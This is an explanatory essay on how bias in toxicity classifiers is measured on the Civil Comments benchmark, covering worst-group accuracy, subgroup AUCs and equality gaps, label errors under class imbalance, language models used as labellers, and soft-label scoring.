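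Splitting the groups by label matters a great deal when positives are rare, because otherwise good results on harmless comments can hide missed toxic ones. A classifier that never flagged anything would have a worst-group accuracy of 68% with eight unsplit groups, which is its accuracy on comments about Black people, but zero with the 16 split groups.

### What balancing the labels changed

Koh and colleagues first trained DistilBERT, a small language model, in the ordinary way, by minimising its average error on the training comments. It classified 92.2% of the test comments correctly, but its worst-group accuracy was only 56.0%. For example, it caught 57.4% of the toxic comments about other religions. They then trained it on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments by sampling the toxic ones more often. Average accuracy fell to 89.8%, and worst-group accuracy rose to 69.2%.

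This change used no information about identities. A classifier trained mostly on harmless comments flags a comment as toxic only when the evidence is strong, and balancing the labels makes it flag comments more readily. For an ideal classifier and a base rate of 8%, training on balanced labels has the same effect as lowering the decision threshold from 0.5 to 0.08.

Adding information about identities helped little. Among the non-toxic groups, comments about Black people had the lowest accuracy, so the researchers tried four methods that also took mentions of Black people into account. These scored between 65.6% and 70.0%. Results improved slightly for comments about Black people but worsened for some other groups, such as non-toxic comments about LGBTQ people. A method that used all 512 combinations of the label and the eight identities did no better.

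Knowing the identities therefore could not fix most of the 44-point shortfall in the worst group, and about 13 points of it came from label imbalance. Identity bias can remain after balancing. The classifier in the earlier table of eight identity groups also had balanced labels, yet it wrongly flagged 28% of harmless comments about Black people, compared with 7% of those about Christians. Worst-group accuracy rises whenever the lowest of the 16 rates goes up, even if a gap like this stays the same or grows.

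### Results from 2026

Newer methods have added a few points. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose superficial features of comments, then edited those features out to see whether a classifier's predictions changed. Six of the ten features they found contained identity words. Another was how often a comment uses "you", which fits Yue's results. They then retrained only the classifier's last layer on data balanced by feature and label.

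*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong et al., 2026) presents MARLA, a method that looks for patterns in a trained model's internal representation that are common among comments the model misclassifies. MARLA then corrects the model's output only along those patterns.

| Source | Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues | Ordinary training | 92.2% | 56.0% |
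| Koh and colleagues | Toxic comments sampled more often | 89.8% | 69.2% |
| Ravuru and Srivastava | Ordinary training (BERT) | 92.6% | 59.0% |
| Ravuru and Srivastava | Last layer retrained on balanced features (BERT) | 91.0% | 71.8% |
| Gourabathina and colleagues | Last layer retrained on balanced labels | 83.0% | 68.5% |
| Gourabathina and colleagues | MARLA | 90.9% | 72.9% |

Balancing labels alone still gets within about four points of the best result here. MARLA reached 72.9% when the researchers chose its settings using all the identity groups, and 71.6% when they used only the accuracy on toxic and on non-toxic comments.

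Identity features made somewhat more difference for Ravuru and Srivastava. The main alternative built its features from the single words most closely associated with toxicity, and its top ten words were all insults. Retraining with those features gave 64.8%, or 68.2% after statistical filtering, compared with 71.8% for the features that included identities.

Differences of a few points between papers are hard to interpret. Gourabathina and colleagues report that ordinary training has a worst-group accuracy of 63.2% in one comparison and 48.0% in another, with average accuracies of 85.4% and 92.3% respectively. The same method could therefore appear to gain 10 points or 25, depending on the baseline.

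### One score, opposite failures

A low worst-group accuracy can mean that a classifier fails to remove abuse or that it removes ordinary discussion, and the score alone doesn't show which. The 59.0% for ordinary training in *UNMASK* comes from missed toxic comments about Christians. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) reports a classifier with a worst-group accuracy of 44.0%. Its worst group is harmless comments about Black people, 56% of which it flags.

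The same ambiguity can determine which features rank higher. In another experiment, Ravuru and Srivastava trained a classifier alongside a simple model restricted to the suspicious features, to reduce the classifier's reliance on them. Worst-group accuracy was 66.0% with their own features and 69.3% with the list of insults, so the insults appear to work better. Yet average accuracy over all 16 groups was almost the same, at 77.6% and 78.1%.

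Compared with the average of three rival feature lists, Ravuru and Srivastava's features raised accuracy on all eight non-toxic groups, by up to 6.1 points, and lowered it on all eight toxic groups, by up to 5.9. The largest improvements were for non-toxic comments about Black and LGBTQ people. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that their features weakened the link between identity and toxicity more than the rival lists did. The benchmark is meant to test that link, but weakening it lowered the classifier's ranking because the classifier also missed more toxic comments about Christians.

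Another explanation is that the classifier flagged fewer comments overall. Raising the decision threshold would also increase accuracy on every non-toxic group and reduce it on every toxic one. Comparing the classifiers at thresholds where they flag the same number of comments would help separate the two explanations.

Koh and colleagues acknowledge that their score counts both kinds of mistakes equally, although a site may care more about one of them. Such a site could weight the mistakes differently or move the decision threshold.

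### Why the lowest of 16 estimates is too low

Even if the classifier and the labels are fixed, measured worst-group accuracy tends to be lower than the true accuracy on the worst group. Each of the 16 rates is an estimate with some random error, and the minimum tends to be one that happens to be too low. In symbols, E[min(X₁, …, X₁₆)] ≤ min(E[X₁], …, E[X₁₆]).

Suppose a classifier's true accuracy is exactly 75% on every group. If we treat the groups as independent and use their sizes in the WILDS test set, the lowest measured accuracy would average about 73.2%, which is 1.8 points below the true accuracy because of chance alone.

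The group with the lowest measured accuracy is also more likely to be small, because small groups have larger random errors. In this example, the 520 toxic comments about other religions would be the worst group in about 22% of test sets, compared with about 0.3% for the 14,179 harmless comments about women. Toxic groups are smaller than non-toxic ones, so one of the eight toxic groups would come last about four times out of five, even though the classifier is equally accurate on every group.

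The bias shrinks as the test set grows. Koh and colleagues made their test set about three times as large as the original to measure worst-group accuracy better. At the original size, the loss in the example would be about 3.1 points. They also averaged the score over five training runs, which reduces the effect of variation between runs but not this bias, because every run uses the same test comments.

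When one group is far worse than the rest, random errors rarely change which group is lowest, and the bias almost disappears. The bias is largest when the groups have similar accuracy. Chance therefore lowers the measured score more for a method that equalizes accuracy across groups than for one that leaves a single group far behind. A researcher can avoid the downward bias by finding the worst group on the validation set and then measuring its accuracy on the test set. This may slightly overstate the true minimum, since the group with the lowest validation accuracy may not be the true worst group.

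### Dropped and merged identities

Koh and colleagues avoided even smaller groups by leaving out the psychiatric or mental illness identity, which the original competition had tested but which had too few comments to estimate accuracy well. Accuracy on those comments seemed higher than on the other groups, so the researchers thought the omission was unlikely to affect the score.

They also merged five identities, including gay, bisexual and transgender, into "LGBTQ", and added the Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist and atheist identities to the existing "other religions" category. After these changes, each identity has at least 500 toxic and 500 non-toxic test comments.

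The religious category is the more questionable of the two, because it could hide a bias like the one Perspective showed against harmless comments about Jewish people. The eight identities also leave out Asian, Latino and heterosexual people, and people with physical disabilities.

### Comparing scores across groups

Worst-group accuracy depends on a decision threshold, whereas the measures that Borkan and colleagues proposed do not. For each identity, they compare the comments that mention it, the subgroup, with all other comments, the background. Three of their measures are AUCs, each calculated on a different selection of comments:

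- Subgroup AUC uses toxic and non-toxic comments from the subgroup.
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) uses toxic comments from the background and non-toxic ones from the subgroup. It is low when harmless comments about the group score higher than toxic comments about other things.
- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) uses non-toxic comments from the background and toxic ones from the subgroup. It is low when toxic comments about the group get low scores.

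The other two measures, the average equality gaps (AEGs), compare comments with the same label. For toxic comments,

Positive AEG = ½ − P(a background comment scores higher than a subgroup comment)

The Negative AEG is the same for non-toxic comments. Both range from −0.5 to 0.5, and a value above zero means that the subgroup tends to score higher. (The paper also defines the gap as an area between two curves. As printed, that version has the opposite sign, but the results follow the formula above.)

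Here is an invented ranking of eight comments:

| Score | Comment |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | Subgroup, toxic |
| 0.85 | Background, toxic |
| 0.80 | Subgroup, toxic |
| 0.70 | Subgroup, non-toxic |
| 0.60 | Background, toxic |
| 0.50 | Subgroup, non-toxic |
| 0.30 | Background, non-toxic |
| 0.10 | Background, non-toxic |

Within the subgroup, both toxic comments score higher than both harmless ones, so Subgroup AUC is 1. BPSN AUC compares the toxic background comments (0.85 and 0.60) with the harmless subgroup comments (0.70 and 0.50). Every pair except 0.60 against 0.70 is in the right order, so the value is three out of four, or 0.75. BNSP AUC is 1. A toxic background comment outscores a toxic subgroup comment in one of four pairs, so the Positive AEG is 0.25. No harmless background comment outscores a harmless subgroup comment, so the Negative AEG is 0.5, its maximum.

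The equality gaps are more sensitive to small biases than the AUCs are. In a simulation by Borkan and colleagues, a small upward shift in the subgroup's scores raised both equality gaps to 0.42 but left all three AUCs at 0.99 or above. With a larger shift, BPSN AUC fell to 0.76. No measure changed when the subgroup's scores were more spread out around the same centre, as long as the scores of toxic and non-toxic comments did not overlap.

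The measures also showed different amounts of improvement from Jigsaw's attempt to fix Perspective. On template sentences with the word "homosexual", BPSN AUC rose from 0.43 for the first version to 0.91 for the sixth, while Negative AEG fell only from 0.50 to 0.45. In the first version, harmless sentences with the word outscored toxic sentences without it more often than not. In the sixth, they seldom did, but they still scored higher than almost all other harmless sentences. The improvement would be much more noticeable on a site that deletes comments above a high threshold than on one that sorts every comment by score.

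### The Kaggle score

Jigsaw's 2019 competition on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests, combined the three AUCs into one score:

score = ¼ · (overall AUC) + ¼ · M(Subgroup AUCs) + ¼ · M(BPSN AUCs) + ¼ · M(BNSP AUCs)

M is a power mean over the N identities, which gives low values extra weight:

M(x₁, …, x_N) = ((x₁⁻⁵ + … + x_N⁻⁵) / N)^(−1/5)

With an exponent of 1 instead of −5, the power mean would be the ordinary average, and as the exponent approaches minus infinity, it approaches the minimum. If a classifier has a BPSN AUC of 0.95 for eight identities and 0.75 for a ninth, the ordinary average is 0.928, the power mean with exponent −5 is 0.908, and the minimum is 0.75.

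A power mean is less sensitive than a minimum to an estimate that is low by chance for one small group, but it also gives little weight to a real problem in one group. In this example, the ninth identity lowers the final score by only about 0.01 compared with a classifier that has 0.95 for all nine. A contestant could make up for that with a small improvement in overall AUC, without reducing the bias.

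### Separate thresholds for separate groups

Koh and colleagues discussed the competition's score with its designers, then replaced it with worst-group accuracy because they wanted a simpler measure. They also objected that Subgroup AUC can mislead because it assumes a classifier can use a different decision threshold for each group.

In the eight-comment example, AUC is 1 within both the subgroup and the background. A site could classify every comment correctly with a threshold of 0.75 for the subgroup and 0.5 for the rest. No single threshold works, because any threshold low enough to flag the toxic background comment at 0.60 also flags the harmless subgroup comment at 0.70. Most sites apply one threshold to every comment, and they would have to identify each comment's subject before they could use separate ones.

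The objection is right about Subgroup AUC on its own, but BPSN and BNSP AUC largely address it. They compare scores across groups, so they fall when a shift in scores prevents one threshold from working for everyone. Subgroup AUC is still useful for checking whether the classifier can distinguish toxic from harmless comments about the group at all, since changing thresholds won't help if it can't.

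The AUC measures average over all possible thresholds, including many that nobody would use, so they can't describe a model's performance at a particular site. Borkan and colleagues warn that results can still differ between thresholds. A site that has chosen a threshold needs error rates at that threshold.

### The label threshold remains

Borkan and colleagues call their measures "threshold agnostic", but the label threshold still affects them. Suppose the background comment with a score of 0.60 got two toxic votes out of four, and the other toxic comments got three or more. It is toxic under the half-or-more rule but non-toxic under a strict majority. Changing the rule changes the measures, although the classifier gives every comment the same score as before:

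| Measure | Half or more | Strict majority |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BPSN AUC | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| BNSP AUC | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Positive AEG | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Negative AEG | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Under a strict majority, all three AUCs are perfect, and only the Negative AEG still indicates a bias. Relabelling one comment has less effect in a large dataset, but changing the label threshold can still change a third of the positives.

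### How uncertain an AUC is

Borkan and colleagues chose AUCs partly because AUCs don't depend on the ratio of toxic to non-toxic comments. Pinned AUC, an earlier measure from the same team, was unreliable when groups had different base rates. Randomly removing half of a group's toxic comments doesn't change the expected values of the newer measures. A group with more borderline comments still tends to have a lower Subgroup AUC, for the same reason that it tends to have a higher false-positive rate.

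The uncertainty of an AUC does depend on the base rate. James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published a common approximation for the standard error in 1982. For an AUC of A, calculated from n₊ toxic and n₋ non-toxic comments,

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₊ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₋ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₊ · n₋)

where Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A). For a group of 1,000 comments and an AUC of 0.90, the standard error is 0.010 if half of the comments are toxic, 0.023 if 8% are and 0.046 if 2% are. At 8%, the 95% margin of error is about 0.05 either way, so the data can't distinguish a good AUC of 0.90 from a mediocre one of 0.86.

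Rare positives make some AUC measures noisier than others. For the group with 80 toxic and 920 non-toxic comments, and a background with 10,000 toxic and 100,000 non-toxic ones, BNSP AUC has a standard error of 0.023. This is no smaller than Subgroup AUC's, despite the large background, because BNSP AUC relies on the group's 80 toxic comments. BPSN AUC relies on the group's 920 non-toxic comments, and its standard error is only 0.004. As with ordinary error rates, it is much easier to detect that harmless comments about a group score too high than that toxic ones score too low. A benchmark with few toxic comments will therefore tend to reveal the first kind of bias more often, even if both are equally common.

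### Which measures are comparable across base rates

*Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance* (Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues, 2024) examines how six common fairness measures respond to rare positives and small groups. Each measure is the difference between two groups in one statistic: accuracy, the share of examples flagged, the true-positive rate, the false-positive rate, precision, or the share of unflagged examples that are actually negative.

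They generated all 553,270,671 ways of dividing 56 examples among the eight cells of two confusion matrices, one per group, rather than starting from a dataset. They treated every possibility as equally likely and looked at how each measure's values were distributed at different base rates and group sizes. All six distributions changed with the base rate, but those for the gaps in accuracy and in the share flagged changed least.

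The true-positive gap became erratic when positives were scarce. If each group has one positive, the gap can only be −100, 0 or 100 points. When every outcome is equally likely, the gap is zero half the time, so the classifier often looks perfectly fair by luck. With 14 positives in each group, the gap is zero only one time in fifteen. The false-positive gap has the same problem when negatives are scarce, which is rarely a concern for toxic comments. Changing the relative size of the groups mattered less, except that the gap in precision began to favour one group over the other.

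A test with real classifiers gave similar results. Brzezinski and colleagues drew samples of 1,100 people from the Adult income data, with base rates from 1% to 99%, and trained six types of classifiers on them. The gaps in accuracy and in the share flagged were the most stable. The gap in true-positive rate was unstable at low base rates, and the gap in precision was even less stable.

Both parts of the study exaggerate the effect of the base rate itself. The number of examples is fixed, so a lower base rate means fewer positives. At 1%, a sample of 1,100 people contains 11 positives, and the researchers tested on only a third of each sample. A benchmark with the same base rate and a thousand positives in each group would have a fairly stable true-positive gap. Treating all confusion matrices as equally likely also gives useless classifiers as much weight as good ones. The researchers defend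 this choice as requiring the fewest assumptions, but accept that using only 56 examples may overstate how often a gap is exactly zero.

A more serious problem for anyone choosing a measure is that stable doesn't mean comparable. In the income experiment, men and women had the same base rate within each sample. Identity groups in Civil Comments don't. Suppose a classifier catches 75% of toxic comments and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones in two groups, with base rates of 28% and 8%. It makes mistakes at the same rates in both, but several of the measures show a gap:

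| Difference between the groups in | Gap (points) | When positives are few |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | 0 | Unstable |
| False-positive rate | 0 | Stable |
| Accuracy | 3 | Stable |
| Share flagged | 13 | Stable |
| Precision | 35 | Very unstable |

Accuracy and the share flagged are stable, but they partly measure the difference in base rates. Only the false-positive gap and BPSN AUC are both stable and unaffected by that difference. Neither can replace the true-positive gap, because neither measures how often the classifier misses abuse aimed at a group.

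## Label errors when toxic comments are rare

Every measure discussed so far is calculated as if the labels were correct, but some are wrong. Because harmless comments far outnumber toxic ones, a large share of the comments labelled toxic can be harmless even if only a small fraction of harmless comments are mislabelled.

### Errors and disputes

Here, a label is an error if a very large group of raters from the same pool would have produced a different one under the same rule. For example, if four raters happen to give a toxic label to a comment that only 30% of the pool would call toxic, that label is an error. If most people in another pool would object to the comment, a toxic label from them is correct, and the two pools disagree about the standard. Asking more raters removes errors but doesn't resolve such disagreements. A prejudice that most of the pool shares doesn't count as an error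 either, however much it distorts the labels.

The correct label also depends on what raters see. Yue compares two sets of labels for 9,903 replies from Civil Comments. The original raters saw each reply alone and labelled 7.2% of them toxic. New raters, who also saw the comment being answered, labelled 1.2% toxic. Label errors can't explain most of that drop. Yue estimates that using an unlimited number of the original raters would lower the toxic share of the whole dataset only from 7.6% to 6.5%. The new raters had more context, and they may also have applied a different standard.

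The same estimate gives a minimum error rate for the toxic labels. If 7.6% of comments are labelled toxic and the true share is 6.5%, at least 14% of the toxic labels are wrong. The figure is higher if the raters also missed some toxic comments, because each missed comment implies one more wrong toxic label. This minimum is approximate because Yue's estimate is rough.

### How imbalance magnifies errors

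Suppose that 500 of 10,000 comments, or 5%, are truly toxic, meaning that very many raters would label them so. Of these, 80% get a toxic label, and so do 3% of the rest. That makes 400 correct toxic labels and 285 wrong ones, so 42% of the comments labelled toxic are not toxic. The non-toxic labels are nearly all correct, with only 100 errors among 9,315. If half of all comments were truly toxic, the same error rates would make only 4% of the toxic labels wrong. In general, the wrong share of the toxic labels is

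(1 − π)b / (πa + (1 − π)b)

where π is the true base rate, a is the share of truly toxic comments that get a toxic label, and b is the share of the others that do.

These error rates are realistic because they are close to the 81% and 2.3% calculated earlier for four average raters in Yue's data. With a single rater's rates (59.5% and 6.5%) and a base rate of 7.6%, 57% of toxic votes go to comments that most of the other raters call non-toxic.

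When a harmless comment is mislabelled as toxic, a classifier that correctly passes it is counted as missing a toxic comment. Suppose a classifier flags 75% of truly toxic comments and 10% of harmless ones, whether or not their labels are right. Among the 685 comments labelled toxic, it flags 300 of the 400 toxic ones and about 29 of the 285 harmless ones, so its measured true-positive rate is 48%.

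| True base rate | Toxic labels that are wrong | Measured true-positive rate (really 75%) | Measured false-positive rate (really 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4% | 72.7% | 21.1% |
| 28% | 9% | 69.3% | 14.8% |
| 8% | 30% | 55.4% | 11.1% |
| 5% | 42% | 48.0% | 10.7% |
| 2% | 65% | 32.9% | 10.3% |

The loss is probably smaller in practice, because most mislabelled harmless comments are borderline, and classifiers flag borderline comments more often. If the classifier flagged 40% of the 285 mislabelled comments instead of 10%, its measured true-positive rate would be 60%.

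The rows for 28% and 8% are the most troubling for a fairness test. If they represent two identity groups, the labels are equally accurate for both and the classifier treats both alike, yet the measured true-positive rates differ by 14 points and the false-positive rates by almost 4. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the classifier misses more of the abuse aimed at the group in the 8% row.

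Two other problems remain even when groups have equal base rates. First, at a base rate of 5%, only 58% of the toxic labels are correct, so a true-positive gap of 5 points is measured as only 2.9 points, and detecting it takes almost four times as many comments labelled toxic. Second, a false-positive gap distorts the measured true-positive rates, because so many of the comments labelled toxic are harmless. Suppose a classifier catches toxic comments about two groups equally often but wrongly flags 20% of harmless comments about the first group and 5% about the second. Its over-flagging will make it seem to catch 6 points more of the toxic comments about the first group.

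### Errors that follow the groups

Yue proves an exact formula for what a labeller's errors do to a contrast, which is a weighted sum of labels whose weights add up to zero. The labeller can be a person, a classifier or a language model. Let Zᵢ be comment i's reference label (1 for toxic, 0 for non-toxic), Yᵢ the labeller's label and wᵢ the comment's weight. L is the contrast, and a and b are now the labeller's true- and false-positive rates over the whole dataset. Then

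L(Y) − L(Z) = (a − b − 1) · L(Z) + Σ wᵢ(Yᵢ − b) + Σ wᵢ(Yᵢ − a)

where the first sum covers the comments with Zᵢ = 0 and the second those with Zᵢ = 1.

If errors are equally likely everywhere, both sums are zero on average and the contrast is multiplied by a − b, so it shrinks but keeps its sign as long as a is larger than b. Only errors that are more common in some places than others can create or reverse a contrast.

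Yue uses the formula for conversations, where a comment's weight depends on its place in a thread. The formula can also be applied to identity groups, although Yue does not do this. If each comment about group A has a weight of 1/n_A and each comment about group B has a weight of −1/n_B, where n_A and n_B are the numbers of comments about each group, then L is the difference between the groups' toxic shares. Suppose that, in both groups, 80% of toxic comments and 3% of non-toxic comments are labeled toxic. If the true toxic shares are 28% and 8%, the labels show a difference of 15.4 points instead of 20.

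Suppose that 8% of the comments about A and 10% of those about B are truly toxic, and that the groups are equally large. A labeller catches 80% of the toxic comments in both groups, but wrongly marks 8% of the harmless comments about A and 3% of those about B. It therefore labels 13.76% of the comments about A toxic and 10.7% of those about B, so the group with fewer toxic comments appears to have more. The difference between A and B moves from −2 to +3.06 percentage points, a change of 5.06. The shrinking term accounts for 0.51 of these points and the uneven false positives for the other 4.55.

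False positives affect the measured contrast more than missed toxic comments do because most comments are harmless. When 8% of comments are toxic, a 5-point difference between the groups in the labeller's false-positive rate moves the measured contrast by 4.6 points. The same difference in the true-positive rate moves it by 0.4 points.

The formula is less reassuring about gaps in a classifier's true-positive rate, because the labels also determine how many comments count as positives and the gap is therefore not a sum with fixed weights. This is why equal errors could produce a 14-point gap in the table above when there was no true gap.

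A common correction is to estimate a and b from a random sample and divide the contrast by a − b. This undoes the shrinking but also enlarges any bias from the uneven errors. In the example, it turns +3.1 points into +4.1, further from the true −2. Yue simulated such corrections for 441 combinations of labeller, dataset and statistic, and in 56% of cases the correction moved the result further from the human-labelled one. Estimating the error rates separately for each group would fix the error in the example, but estimating a requires truly toxic comments about each group, and those are scarce.

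High overall agreement with human labels does not guarantee accuracy on comments about a small group either. The counts in Borkan and colleagues imply that only about 2,500 of 1.8 million comments mention transgender people. A labeller could mislabel every one of these and still agree with the human labels on more than 99.8% of the dataset.

### Training on faulty labels

A classifier can also learn errors from its training labels. Nanda, Gowal and Uesato (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels*, asked how best to combine a few good labels with many biased ones. They treated the human labels in Civil Comments as the good ones. To make biased labels, they trained neural networks on half of the comments, stopped the training early and used the networks to label most of the other half. This gave 878,620 synthetic labels and left 46,232 human ones. The synthetic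 labels matched the human ones on about 95% of comments, only slightly more than the 92% that would match if every comment were labelled non-toxic.

A classifier trained only on the human labels had an AUC of about 0.94, the same as one trained on the human and synthetic labels without distinguishing between them, although it had a twentieth of the data. Training on all the labels and then again on the human labels alone gave the best AUC, about 0.949, and the best average Subgroup AUC and BPSN AUC over 13 identity groups. However, the classifier trained only on human labels did best on the Negative AEG.

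That last difference is tiny. In every model, a harmless comment about an identity group received a higher toxicity score than a harmless comment from the background between 67.7% and 68.2% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased model. Nearly all of this bias must have come from something other than the synthetic labels, such as the human labels or a larger number of borderline comments about these groups. The results also depended heavily on the accuracy of the synthetic labels. When Nanda and colleagues improved it slightly, the benefit of the extra round of training fell from 0.006 to 0.001. They warn against extrapolating from one dataset and one type of model.

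Other researchers flip training labels at random. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this with the WILDS version of Civil Comments, left the test labels unchanged, and measured worst-group accuracy over the usual 16 groups.

| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
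| Group DRO | 69.0% | 57.6% | 57.2% | 50.1% |
| KNN-RAD | 69.6% | 65.0% | 62.7% | 62.9% |
| AFR | 66.2% | 64.6% | 65.4% | 63.3% |
| POTER | 71.0% | 68.4% | 64.2% | 63.1% |

Group DRO gives extra weight to whichever group the model is doing worst on. Wrong labels look like hard cases, so this method can end up emphasising errors. KNN-RAD first corrects labels by comparing each example with similar ones. POTER, the researchers' own method, favours training comments that resemble a small trusted set with the same label. AFR normally emphasises examples that an earlier model got wrong, but with noisy labels the best settings hardly did so and mainly balanced toxic and non-toxic comments. Jo and colleagues think this was enough because the main imbalance in the benchmark is the scarcity of toxic comments, which fits what Koh and colleagues found. At 30%, KNN-RAD, POTER and AFR are within a point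 of one another, too close to rank given the variation between training runs.

Flipping every label with the same probability harms some groups more than others. The training set has 24,292 non-toxic and 2,446 toxic comments about Christians. Flipping 10% of these labels gives about 2,430 non-toxic comments a toxic label and leaves about 2,200 toxic comments correctly labeled, so 52% of the toxic labels are wrong. For comments about Black people, where 3,111 of 9,896 are toxic, the same flip rate makes 20% of the toxic labels wrong.

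Label errors can do more damage when they are concentrated in small groups. In a set of bird photographs, Jo and colleagues flipped labels only in the two rarest combinations of bird and background. As the share of flipped labels in those groups rose from 10% to 60%, worst-group accuracy fell from 88.1% to 7.5% for KNN-RAD and from 90.0% to 78.3% for POTER. They ran this test only on images.

Random errors can also make a classifier rely more on a shortcut, such as an identity term, as Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, explain. Suppose a shortcut gives the right answer for 900 of 1,000 training examples, while the real rule is always right. A classifier that fits its training data perfectly must memorise 100 exceptions if it uses the shortcut and none if it uses the rule. After someone flips 25% of the labels, it must memorise 300 with the shortcut and 250 with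 the rule. The rule's advantage has halved. For n examples, a shortcut that is right on a share γ of them and a share η of flipped labels, the advantage is

n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η)

If the shortcut is also simpler to learn, the trained model may now rely on it. The proof covers linear classifiers with enough spare features to memorise every example, so it only suggests what might happen in language models.

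Qiao and Low found that flipping 10% of labels in Civil Comments lowered the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training from 89.8% to 67.9%, and flipping 25% lowered it to 55.4%. They used only four groups, defined by the label and whether a comment mentions Black people, so these scores aren't comparable with the 16-group scores. Group DRO did slightly better than ordinary training with 10% of labels flipped and no better with 25%.

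### Language models as labellers

Language models can disagree with human raters far more often than the raters disagree with one another. On a sample of 60,668 comments, Claude Haiku 5.5 called about three times as many comments toxic as the raters' majority did. It flagged 65.0% of the comments the majority called toxic and 18.8% of the rest. Because the majority called few comments toxic, about 78% of Haiku's toxic labels went to comments the majority considered non-toxic. For Sonnet 5.5, the figure is 79%.

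Not all of these labels are errors. Haiku doesn't belong to the rater pool, and some of its labels may only reflect a lower threshold for toxicity. Its sensitivity to the word "you" is harder to defend. Haiku labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they". When Yue changed "you" to "they" in clearly harmless comments at least two levels down in a thread, the share that Haiku flagged fell from 28.4% to 19.5%. The reverse change in other harmless replies raised the share from 9.8% to 14.6%. No human rated the rewritten comments, and a rude remark may be milder in the third person. But among comments to which no rater had objected in any way, Haiku also flagged 42.9% of those with four or more second-person words, compared with 8.3% of those with none.

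More careful prompts increased the error in Haiku's trend of toxicity by reply depth, which was 1.24 percentage points per level on the sample with the original prompt. Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic increased the error by 0.26 points. Showing it eight labelled examples increased the error by 0.29 points but slightly improved its agreement with the raters, so choosing the prompt with the best agreement would have made the trend less accurate.

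Such errors would be more common for one identity group than another if comments about that group address other people more often. Haiku flags harmless comments that contain a second-person word 16.9 percentage points more often than those that don't. If 50% of the harmless comments about group A and 30% of those about group B contain one, Haiku would wrongly flag 3.4 percentage points more of the harmless comments about A, even if the identity itself had no effect on its labels. Using these labels to test another classifier could also hide that classifier's bias. Detoxify also over-flags comments containing "you", though much less, and some of its false positives would match Haiku's wrong labels and be counted as correct.

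Yue does not report error rates by identity group, but one of the paper's checks could be adapted to study them. This placebo test calculates a contrast using only comments that the human majority called non-toxic. A labeller whose errors are evenly spread should show no contrast there, but borderline comments can be unevenly spread too, so the test compares the result with a single human rater's. For identity groups, it would compare the model's false-positive gap with a single rater's. There are enough harmless comments for this, since 3,000 about each group would allow a 2.8-point difference in the model's rates to be detected with 80% power if false-positive rates are near 19%. Checking whether the model misses more toxic comments about one group is harder, because detecting a 5-point gap between rates near 65% takes about 1,430 toxic comments per group.

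## Testing for bias without a single majority label

If a benchmark publishes its raters' votes, researchers can test a classifier for bias without first deciding which comments are toxic. Some methods require only the fraction of raters who called each comment toxic. Others require each rater's individual votes or group membership, and few datasets have that information for enough toxic comments.

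### Sweeping the label threshold

The easiest alternative is to report the gap at every label threshold, which takes no new votes or training. A gap can be zero at one threshold and several points at another, as in the earlier example with four raters. A site that removes only severe abuse can look up the result for three or four votes, and a stricter site the result for one.

A threshold sweep doesn't give a single ranking of classifiers, because the best one may change with the threshold. Running a significance test at each threshold also produces more false alarms, though fewer than the same number of independent tests would, because the tests share most of their comments.

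### Scoring against vote fractions

A soft label turns the votes into one score without rounding them. A comment that three of four raters called toxic counts as three quarters of a positive and one quarter of a negative. If qᵢ is a comment's vote fraction and ŷᵢ is 1 when the classifier flags it and 0 otherwise, then

soft true-positive rate = Σ ŷᵢqᵢ / Σ qᵢ

soft false-positive rate = Σ ŷᵢ(1 − qᵢ) / Σ (1 − qᵢ)

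If every comment has the same number of raters, the soft true-positive rate is the share of all toxic votes that went to flagged comments. It is also the average of the true-positive rates in the sweep, weighted by the number of positives at each threshold. In the four-rater example, the soft true-positive rate is 51.5% for group A and 48.2% for group B. The soft false-positive rate is 6.5% for group A and 3.6% for group B.

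Soft labels give a somewhat more precise estimate of the true-positive rate when toxic comments are scarce. With 10,000 comments about group B, the margin of error is 3.2 points, compared with 4.0 under the half-or-more rule. The improvement is roughly the same as increasing the number of positives from 600 to 900.

They also depend less on how many people rated a comment. If 30% of the rater pool objects to a comment, its vote fraction averages 0.3 with either four or ten raters, but its chance of a toxic label drops from 35% with four to 15% with ten. The average stays at 0.3 only if the number of raters is fixed in advance. If a comment gets six more raters whenever the first four disagree, as Yue suspects happened in Civil Comments, the average falls to 0.26.

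The main drawback of soft scoring is that it counts disagreement among raters against the classifier. A classifier that reproduces the half-or-more labels perfectly has a soft true-positive rate of only 80% for group A and 73% for group B, because lone objections make up 20% of the toxic votes on comments about A and 27% of those about B. The gap between the groups is therefore 7 points under soft scoring and zero under majority labels.

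Small adjustments to the vote fraction can do much more damage. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) rescored hate speech classifiers on 1,200 TikTok items with three to six raters each. One of its two soft labels was (k + 1)/(N + 2), for k positive votes from N raters, which avoids treating a few unanimous votes as certainty. But the formula gives a value of 1/6 to every comment that none of four raters objected to, which distorts the results when positives are rare. In the four-rater example, it would raise group B's toxic share from 5.5% to 20%, and nearly three quarters of that 20% would come from comments that no rater objected to. The true-positive gap would grow from 3.3 points to 14. A correction based on the base rate would distort the result much less.

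### The smallest errors and gaps that are possible

Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, use soft labels to estimate how well any classifier could do. They define a soft label c as the probability that an example is positive, given its features and its group. The classifier with the fewest errors flags everything with c of at least ½. Its error rate is the average of min(c, 1 − c), and its true-positive rate in a group is

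Σ cᵢ · [cᵢ ≥ ½] / Σ cᵢ

where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The calculation needs only soft labels and group membership, without the comments themselves or a trained model.

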